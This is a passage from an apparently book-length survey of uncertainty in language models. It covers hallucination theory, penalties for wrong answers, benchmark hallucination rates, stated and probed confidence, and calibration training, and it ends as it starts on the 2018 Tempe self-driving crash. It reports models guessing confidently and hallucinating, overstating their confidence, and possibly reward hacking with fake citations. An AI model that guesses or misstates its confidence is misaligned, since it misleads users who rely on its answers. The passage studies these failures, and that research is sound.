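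Later work has addressed some practical weaknesses of semantic entropy. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also paraphrases the question, so that the result depends less on one phrasing, and makes the grouping of answers more stable. It beat strong alternatives on two question sets. Sampling many answers takes a lot of computation, so Kossen and colleagues trained a small probe to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activity. Long answers contain many claims, so two of them rarely imply each other in full. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) therefore tests one claim at a time, sorting 25 fresh answers by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

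A harder problem is that the method needs answers to vary when the model is unsure, and *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* notes that models trained to follow instructions may give similar answers even then. That training is a likely cause.

### What happens to calibration after pretraining

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in a huge collection of text by minimizing cross-entropy. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, often by reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored outputs more likely.

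In 2023 OpenAI published a comparison of GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprinted. The test used multiple-choice questions answered with A, B, C or D. Each claim then has a single wording, so the probability of the letter can serve as the model's confidence in the claim. GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards.

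A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that, on a group of similar questions, A is right 70% of the time and B 30%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model outputs A with probability 0.7, for the same reason that a digit network settles on 0.7 for an ambiguous 7. Now suppose post-training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that outputs A with probability $q$ earns, on average,

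$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

This is highest at $q = 1$, so the best policy is to answer A every time, and the output no longer contains the 0.7. Semantic entropy also misses the uncertainty, because ten identical answers have an entropy of zero even if answers like them are wrong 30% of the time. Real post-training mixes many kinds of reward and may not go to this extreme, but rewarding correct answers pushes in this direction.

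GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer studies provide less direct evidence because they test only finished models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, most models had calibration errors above 70% in 2025. That figure is based on the confidence that models state in words, which can differ from their token probabilities. Better recent evidence comes from an experiment on whether models withhold answers when errors are penalized. The experiment developed from a theory of why models produce falsehoods.

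### Why pretraining produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season. Such plausible falsehoods are usually called hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would cause them even if the training text contained no errors.

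Their argument compares generating statements with a task that looks easier, telling valid statements from errors. Half of the statements in this second task are valid ones from the same source as the training text, and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier. A program looks up the probability that the model gives a statement and labels the statement valid if this is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, then

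$$\text{generation error} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{classification error} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and "I don't know" is left out as an answer, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one, so the threshold is 1/364. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier labels every date an error. It therefore catches all the errors but mislabels all the valid statements, for a classification error of 1/2. With $\delta$ at zero, the formula gives a generation error of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

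The proof works because both kinds of classification mistake lead to errors in generation. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model must give that statement a fairly high probability and will sometimes output it. If the classifier rejects a valid statement, the model gives it too little probability, and most of the missing probability goes to false statements.

The term $\delta$ is the difference between the model's output and real text in the share of statements above the threshold. Pretraining keeps $\delta$ small, because if the shares differed, scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down would reduce the cross-entropy. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it has a large $\delta$ because its output is so unlike real text. Kalai and colleagues call a small $\delta$ a form of calibration, so by their definition a model that never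 hallucinates must be badly calibrated. Their definition differs from calibration in the sense of agreement between confidence and frequency. A model could decline to answer whenever it was unsure, have a large $\delta$, and still be right on 90% of the claims it made with 90% confidence.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues use a method of Alan Turing's to estimate how many birthdays are missing from the training text. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of similar questions will be about people whose birthdays are missing from it. A pretrained model should therefore be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

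The exact bound subtracts some corrections. For $N$ statements about birthdays, it holds with 99% probability that

$$\text{error} \ge \text{share appearing once} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

If the share is 20% and $\delta$ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 19% for a billion statements and 8% for a million. For 10,000 statements it is negative, so the bound is uninformative.

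The floor concerns arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. Spelling follows patterns, so models rarely get it wrong, and country capitals appear so often that the share appearing only once is near zero. The floor doesn't explain why models have often invented references, since publications usually get mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a second cause, a model that represents its subject poorly. Their clearest example is IBM's type of language model, which predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it sees only "out of", so it can't tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If sentences about men and women are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. In a newer example, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", whereas DeepSeek-R1 wrote out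 the letters first and correctly answered 1.

Because the theory allows two causes of error, it can explain almost any error after the fact, so its prediction about facts that appear once is the part most worth testing. Miao and Kearns tested it in simulations that varied how much of the training data was novel. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), hallucination changed as Kalai and Vempala had predicted in an earlier version of the theory. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of their bound on hallucination becomes uninformative once the training set is large enough, unless one assumes something about how regular the probabilities of facts are. It is therefore easier to prove that a calibrated model will produce some false output than to prove how often it will.

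### A price for wrong answers

Post-training is supposed to remove these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests hinder this by rewarding guesses. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so guessing scores higher on average than declining to answer. For example, an answer with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points. Only one of the ten widely used tests they examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and its scoring rules might still rank a fair answer with factual errors above "I don't know".

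The revised version published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, though it made nearly four times as many errors.

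The proposed remedy is a penalty $L$ for each wrong answer. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p - (1-p)L$, and declining scores 0. Answering is worthwhile when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make the break-even point a chosen confidence $t$, set $t = L/(1+L)$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) With a penalty of 3, an answer that is 80% likely to be right scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, and one that is 70% likely to be right scores 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2.

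Penalties for guessing are familiar from school exams. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should include the penalty, so that a model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and decline when the penalty is high. When they told GPT-5-mini that declining earned nothing, its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instructions.

They then tested a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models of early 2026. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and declined to give an answer if it judged that the two disagreed. The table gives the results when the question did not mention scoring. The figures for wrong answers are approximate because they come from subtracting one published score from another.

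| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 8% |

The check removed more wrong answers than right ones from every model, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When the question stated the scoring, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested, including zero. The result at zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because for that test the experimenters changed the check to pick the better of the two answers instead of declining.

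The same experiment measured overconfidence. Without the check, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, although the questions stated the reward for declining. This means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers each model chose to give were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than nine-tenths at a penalty of 9. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough, and each would have scored higher by declining every question.

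### Objections

In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing, a university researcher, accepts the mathematics but doubts that companies will act on it. Xing argues that users want confident answers to everything and that working out how sure a model is takes extra computation. Kalai and colleagues can reply that a confidence threshold stated in the question lets the same model guess for one user and decline to answer another. They concede, though, that people rarely state one. Someone therefore has to choose a default, and Xing's point about business incentives applies to that choice.

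Training a model to obey a threshold is also harder than stating one. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a fixed penalty during training teaches one level of caution, whatever the user needs. Wu and colleagues had put the threshold in the prompt during training, but found that their model didn't learn to behave differently at different thresholds. The 2026 paper proposes a training method meant to fix this.

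Others think hallucination can't be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of questions and a calculator, and output "I don't know" to everything else. Both can be right, because errors are avoidable only if "I don't know" counts as a valid answer rather than a failure to match the truth. Most users would probably prefer to count it as valid, as long as the program still answers some useful questions.

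The claim that scoring makes hallucinations persist has the least support. The experiment with the consistency check shows that accuracy scores would discourage one remedy, but it doesn't measure how much of any model's behavior comes from such scores. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related criticism that the theory attributes hallucinations to both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing without separating the two experimentally. Post-training may also add another kind of error, since human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

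### How often leading models guess

Some tests now penalize errors. One is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of difficult factual questions run by the firm Artificial Analysis. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer loses 1 point and a right answer gains 1. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. In October 2026 this rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

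These percentages are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined, rather than among all questions. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the other ten wrongly has a rate of 100%, while a model that gets ten right and one wrong and declines 89 has a rate of about 1%. Artificial Analysis reported in September 2026 that MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the test, 1%, while much better-known models had the top accuracy and net scores. A wrong answer also isn't always a guess, since a model may have learned the error from its training text.

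Other measures called "hallucination rate" can give very different figures. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first listed a rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% within hours, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI's figure measures something else, so it isn't comparable to the 59%.

For two of the models, the shares of right and wrong answers can be calculated from the net score and the hallucination rate. If $c$ is the share of right answers, $h$ the hallucination rate and $s$ the net score as a fraction, then $s = c - h(1-c)$, so $c = (s+h)/(1+h)$. Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, or about 65% right, 17% wrong and 17% declined or partial. Carbon had a net score of 54, or about 59% right, 5% wrong and 37% declined or partial. Per hundred questions, Opus 5.5 gave about seven more right answers than Carbon and about 13 more wrong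 ones, so in effect it answered 20 more questions and got a third of them right.

Which model is better therefore depends on the cost of an error:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 59 |
| 1 | 48 | 54 |
| 3 | 13 | 45 |
| 9 | −91 | 18 |

The two score the same when the penalty for a wrong answer is about half the credit for a right one. The rows for penalties of 3 and 9 use answers the models gave under the test's usual instructions, so a model that was told the penalty and responded well to it might do better.

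Answering fewer questions doesn't fully explain Carbon's advantage. Withholding Opus 5.5's answers at random until it gave as many as Carbon would leave about 50 right and 13 wrong, compared with Carbon's 59 and 5. So either Carbon mostly declines questions it would have gotten wrong, or it can correctly answer different questions, or both. The published figures don't show which. They also come from different effort settings, maximum for Astra and Opus 5.5 and high for the two Gemini models.

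Argon's 4% appears to come with a larger loss of accuracy. Its net score was outside the top three, so it was at most 46. That means its accuracy was below 49%, at least ten points lower than Carbon's. The gap may include both questions it declined but could have answered correctly and facts it never learned.

Models have become much more willing to decline. Gemini 3 Pro led the test at its launch in November 2025 with a net score of 13, from an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It was wrong on about 41% of the questions. Less than a year later, Carbon was wrong on about 5%. Accuracy rose by only about six points, so most of the improvement in the net score came from giving fewer wrong answers. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions between the two results, which probably hides some growth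 in knowledge. Still, the change is hard to reconcile with the view that no company would sell a model that often declines to answer.

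## What language models say about their confidence and what they encode, 2022 to 2026

When a language model declines to answer, the user learns little about how doubtful the answer would have been. To learn more, the user can ask the model for a percentage, called its stated confidence. Unlike a token probability, this figure applies to a whole claim. But the model generates "90%" as it does any other text, so the figure may only imitate how people write. Researchers have therefore tested how well stated confidence predicts correct answers, and whether a model's internal activity predicts them better.

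### Early hopes

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false. They used the probability of the token "True" as the model's confidence. Larger models were better at judging their answers, and showing a model several of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped. Calibration was good when the prompt included worked examples and worse when it didn't.

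Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. Predictions from models trained on trivia still helped separate the math and coding problems a model could solve from those it couldn't, but they were poorly calibrated on these problems. When two models of similar ability had learned from different text, each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's, so the predictions partly reflected what that particular model had learned, not only how hard a question is for any model.

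In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They measured how often GPT-3 was right on each type of question and used that rate as the target confidence. These targets were crude, since "10 × 10" could get a low one because GPT-3 was bad at most two-digit multiplication. They trained GPT-3 on addition and subtraction, then tested it on other types of question.

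GPT-3 could learn to state a useful confidence, but the skill carried over only partly to new kinds of question. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.341 for a constant forecast chosen to fit the training questions. On multiplication and division, its stated confidence scored 0.155, no better than the constant forecast's 0.153.

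### Measurements in 2026

In *Confidence Bench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. It has 50 questions of each of four types: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026. For each question, the model chose one of four options and stated the probability that its answer was right. The group ran the test three times.

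Of the 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence (0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25²).

A model can miss that baseline without being badly calibrated. For example, a model that is right on 70% of the questions and states 70% every time scores 0.21. But Flash-Lite was poorly calibrated, because it scored worse than 0.25, the worst a perfectly calibrated forecaster can score at any level of accuracy. The best models were well calibrated and also tended to be more confident in their correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was right 82.7% of the time, scored better than the 0.143 it would have received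 for stating 83% every time.

Some of the differences have little to do with uncertainty. OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models often refused to quote words from books, mostly for copyright reasons, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random guess at 25%. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any of the 15 models.

A study of a more recent model on much harder problems found worse calibration. On August 12, 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each and then worked on them until September 1. The group excluded 13 problems that were already solved or faultily worded. The model settled nine of the remaining 87, and the group checked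 its proofs in the proof assistant Lean. Its stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implied about 54 successes, but its actual success rate was 10.3%.

| Stated probability | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, compared with 0.093 for predicting the actual success rate every time. The ratings were still somewhat useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. A mathematician who had tried only the 17 problems rated 0.75 or higher would have found four of the nine solutions. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model often gave high ratings to problems with a structure it could exploit, but it repeatedly treated a plausible first step as if it were most of a proof.

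The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The model was asked for problems with at least a 50% chance of being solved, so it could not give lower figures and still produce the list. Choosing the problems that looked easiest also tends to select those whose difficulty the model underestimated most. The evidence that the model ranked problems usefully is weak, because it comes from nine successes and some of the solved problems shared an argument. Even so, the gap of 51 percentage points is too large for users to take the stated figures at face value.

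### Finding signals with probes

A model's activity may contain a better estimate than the one it states. This uncertainty is implicit, and researchers usually extract it with a probe. At each layer, a language model represents each token of text as a list of several thousand numbers, $h_1$ to $h_d$. A linear probe predicts something from them with a weighted sum:

$$\hat{p} = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + \dots + w_d h_d + b$$

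To build a probe for accuracy, a researcher asks the model many questions, records its internal activity on each, and measures how often it answers each one correctly. The researcher then fits the probe's weights on some of the questions and tests the probe on the rest. The fitted weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, and the predicted accuracy rises as activity moves in that direction.

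In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Miao and Ungar fitted such probes to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activity at the end of the prompt, before it began to answer. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe's readings correlated at 0.80 with how often the model was right over 50 attempts. A separate probe predicted the confidence the model would state.

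The two probes pointed in almost unrelated directions. Researchers compare directions $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

This measure is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. It stayed below 0.04 at every layer. As a simplified example, imagine that the model's activity consisted of just two numbers, and that the accuracy probe used only the first and the confidence probe only the second. Changing the first number would then alter the predicted accuracy but not the confidence the model was predicted to state. Such a separation would help explain how a model's activity can encode a good estimate of its accuracy while the model states a poor one.

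In a space with thousands of dimensions, though, two directions chosen at random are also nearly at right angles, so the result means that these two are no more alike than chance would make them. The result also depends on the method. Miao and Ungar also tried defining each direction by subtracting the average activity in low cases from the average in high cases. With this method, the cosine reached 0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, and fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt also asked it to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination", but they measured the activity before the model had written any reasoning, so the request alone produced the difference.

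Miao and Ungar then used the probe to correct the models' stated confidence. For each question, they added a multiple of the confidence direction to the model's activity until its stated confidence was close to the probe's estimate. On math problems, this reduced calibration error from 35.1% to 3.3% for Mistral-7B and from 36.0% to 10.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment shows that activity along this direction controls the stated confidence. The method adds little as a repair, because a developer who can read the probe could show its estimate to the user.

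### When a model computes its stated confidence

A model might compute its confidence only when asked, or it might compute it while answering and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break, and then instructions to rate its confidence. A language model's activity at one token can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so any confidence signal at the line break must have formed independently of the instructions that follow.

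In one experiment, the group took a question on which the model stated high confidence and replaced its activity at the line break with activity from a low-confidence question. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. Activity from another high-confidence question had much less effect. Changes at the line break had the most effect in middle layers, and changes at the last token before the rating did so a few layers later, as one would expect if the model stores the signal and then retrieves it.

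Kumaran and colleagues also blocked connections between tokens. With a short prompt, they stopped the last token from drawing on the question and answer, and the stated confidence changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control test. When they blocked its access to the line break instead, the stated confidence changed in about 21% of cases. Since it stayed the same in most cases, there must be other routes.

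The stored signal is more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activity at the line break explained 38%. Even so, Gemma's stated confidence was worse at separating right from wrong answers than the average log probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

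These results are more consistent with Miao and Ungar's than they first appear. Kumaran and colleagues studied a larger model's judgment of an answer it had already given, while Miao and Ungar mostly studied small models that had not yet answered. In both cases, stated confidence comes from a signal inside the model, and that signal can be a mediocre predictor of accuracy.

### Is decodable uncertainty represented?

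Kumaran and colleagues could also decode the model's confidence at tokens where changing the activity had no effect, so a successful probe doesn't prove that a network uses what the probe finds. The scanned smudge is an extreme case, because its pixels contain the information a good digit network needs to calculate a probability of 0.7 for "1", but nobody would say that the scanner represents a degree of belief. Researchers can study this problem most precisely in small tasks where they can calculate the correct posterior.

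Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, trained small networks on nine tasks from the study of perception. In the simplest, a network receives two noisy cues to the same quantity, such as the sight and sound of an object, and estimates its position. The reliability of each cue varies from one trial to the next. If the noise in cues $x_1$ and $x_2$ follows bell curves with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and all positions are equally likely beforehand, the best estimate is

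$$\hat{z} = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Suppose sight puts the object at 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and sound puts it at 16 with a standard deviation of 2. Sight gets four times the weight of sound, so the estimate is 11.2. The posterior is a bell curve around that estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.89.

The networks learned from the true positions alone, without any probabilities, and their estimates were nearly optimal. But a network can output 11.2 without keeping the 0.89. To test whether the network had kept it, Orhan and Ma froze its middle layer and connected that layer to a new network that also received a third cue. The new network needs the 0.89 to weight the third cue correctly. It performed almost as well as possible, so the frozen layer must have kept that information.

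The test also worked for a second task, in which the two cues concern different quantities and the network estimates their sum. A third task was to track a moving quantity through noisy measurements. The best method, called a Kalman filter, updates its estimate at each step:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{prediction} + K\,(\text{measurement} - \text{prediction})$$

The fraction $K$ depends on how uncertain the prediction is compared with the measurement. It is 0.5 when the two are equally uncertain and 0.8 when the measurement has a quarter of the prediction's variance. Orhan and Ma argued that a network that tracks well must store its uncertainty from step to step, and concluded that probabilistic inference emerges naturally in ordinary networks.

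Kalburge and Lengyel (2025), in *When sufficiency is insufficient*, pointed out that a middle layer could pass the third-cue test just by copying its inputs, because the new network could then weigh the two original cues itself. They therefore also required a layer that represents the posterior to discard everything else about the inputs. If the cues swap values, so that sound gives 10 with a standard deviation of 1 and sight gives 16 with a standard deviation of 2, the posterior is the same, and a layer that keeps only the posterior would respond the same way.

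They trained networks on the two-cue task, the sum and the tracking task, then fitted probes to recover both the posterior and the inputs. For comparison, they built one network that copied its inputs and another that contained only the posterior. On the two-cue task and the sum, the probes recovered the posterior fairly well, but they also recovered the inputs about as well as they did from the copying network. The tracking networks lost some information about old measurements, though far less than the ideal filter would. Their posteriors were harder to recover than those in either comparison network, even when the middle layer had only five units and so had little room for copies of the inputs.

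Kalburge and Lengyel acknowledge that discarding the inputs is a strict requirement, since a brain or a network might need them for another task. They also tested a weaker requirement, that a simple linear probe can read the posterior from the layer, whatever else the layer contains. The copying network passed this test on the two-cue task, so passing it there means little. The trained networks partly met the weaker requirement on the sum but did not meet it on the tracking task.

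The negative result is consistent with Orhan and Ma's measurements. The networks did take reliability into account, but they seem to have done so by rearranging their inputs, without first computing a posterior that another system could use. They also had at most 200 units in the middle layer, and training rewarded them only for a good estimate. Language models are much larger and learn to output probabilities, and nobody can calculate the correct posterior for most questions people ask them. The study shows that decoding uncertainty from a model's activity doesn't prove that the model encodes such a posterior, but because of these differences it doesn't show that language models lack one.

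### Does a model have degrees of belief?

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model usually mean literally that it has a mental state like a person's degree of belief. They consider it plausible that models have such states but find the evidence inconclusive. Probes can predict from a model's activity whether a sentence is true, but that activity need not be a belief. In principle, it could be something like a desire whose strength happens to correlate with truth. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees.

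Keeling and Street also doubt that the usual methods would measure degrees of belief if models had them. A single stated confidence figure is partly a matter of chance, because a program samples it from several possible figures. Asking many times and counting the answers reduces the role of chance, but the counts depend on settings that the user chooses, such as temperature. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.75 and "no" with probability 0.25 at a temperature of 1, it answers "yes" with probability 0.9 at a temperature of 0.5. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, but say researchers still have no reason to think that the resulting frequencies match a degree of belief.

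Later work supports the worry about measurement. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared how decisively models word their reasoning with three estimates of their internal confidence in each step. When the model QwQ-32B worked on Humanity's Last Exam, its average confidence was 0.82 by a method that uses internal activity, 0.61 by token probabilities, and 0.70 by sampling each step again. Its wording scored 0.55 for decisiveness, which seemed far too cautious by the first estimate but only slightly too cautious by the second. The estimates differ partly because of scaling, since the token method divides its raw score by 8 to fit it between 0 and 1.

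The experiments by Kumaran and colleagues slightly strengthen the case that language models have degrees of belief, because they found a graded internal state that affects what a model reports and doesn't just correlate with it. They didn't test whether this state also guides other choices, such as whether to bet or to look something up, as a person's degree of belief does. Users who only want reliable confidence figures can check calibration without settling whether models have beliefs. Lin and colleagues noted that a model could even be well calibrated by imitating a well-calibrated person.

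### Training models to state accurate confidence

Post-training that rewards only correct answers encourages guessing, and it gives a model no reason to state its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. A model states a confidence $q$ with each answer and earns 1 if the answer is right, minus the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

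$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals the probability $p$ that the answer is right. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 if the model states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%. When $q = p$, the expected reward is $p^2$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

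A cross-entropy penalty lacks this second property. With it, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better to give an obviously wrong answer and state 0% confidence, which earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions about short passages, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed for an answer. With the ordinary reward, the model got 63.0% right and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had stated 100% confidence every time. With the new reward, it got 62.1% right, its calibration error was 0.03, and its AUROC was 0.69, up from 0.50. The new reward also improved calibration on six unfamiliar sets of questions, though the stated confidence was still far off. The calibration error on those sets averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the ordinary reward and 0.40 before either kind of training.

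In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues used the same reward to train Qwen3-8B, which already had reasoning training, on math problems. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not improve. The model had learned to state somewhat lower confidence overall, without getting better at giving its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of math problems than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

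Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the confidence figures the model stated before this training. Fewer than 5% of its responses stated a confidence below 50%, even though many of its answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward figures the model produces, so the model learns slowly to use those it rarely states. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 98% of its attempts and 30% in the other 2%. By Wang and colleagues' formula, training pushes the model toward 30% about 13 times more weakly than if it stated each figure half the time.

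To fix this, they first train the model to give a wider range of confidence figures. They sample 50 answers to each question and give each answer a target halfway between the question's success rate and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30% of the answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.65 and the wrong ones 0.15, so the average is still 0.30. They then train the model on an equal number of examples for each target. This improved both calibration and ranking for all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried. Damani and colleagues had improved the ranking without this step, perhaps because they started from a model without earlier post-training and because missing paragraphs are a visible sign that an answer may be wrong.

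A small experiment failed for a similar reason. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) trained Gemma 3 4B to state how often it answered a trivia question correctly in ten attempts. The preregistered plan used only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. Nearly all the targets were therefore 95%. The trained model stated high confidence almost every time, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. A probe on the original model's activity had reached 0.805, so that model encoded much better information than it stated.

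Cacioli then put the excluded questions back, a change not in the plan, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the targets. But the model trained on the real targets now almost always stated its confidence as 5% or 95%. It was right on 77.1% of the answers it gave at 95% and 22.3% of those it gave at 5%. A developer could replace the stated 95% and 5% with 77% and 22%, but the training also lowered the model's accuracy on trivia from 57.2% to 49.7%.

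## Systems that act on uncertain information, 2016 to 2026

An accurate confidence estimate prevents harm only if a person or a later step of the program responds to it. Someone who gets a doubtful answer to a trivia question can look it up, but a program that drives a car has to act within seconds, usually before anyone can check its interpretation of the road. In a fatal crash in 2018, a car's software produced several signs that it had not identified the object ahead, but none of them caused the car to brake.

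### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Software was driving the car, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car approached at about 44 mph and was traveling at about 39 mph when it hit her. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's records, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the sequence almost second by second.

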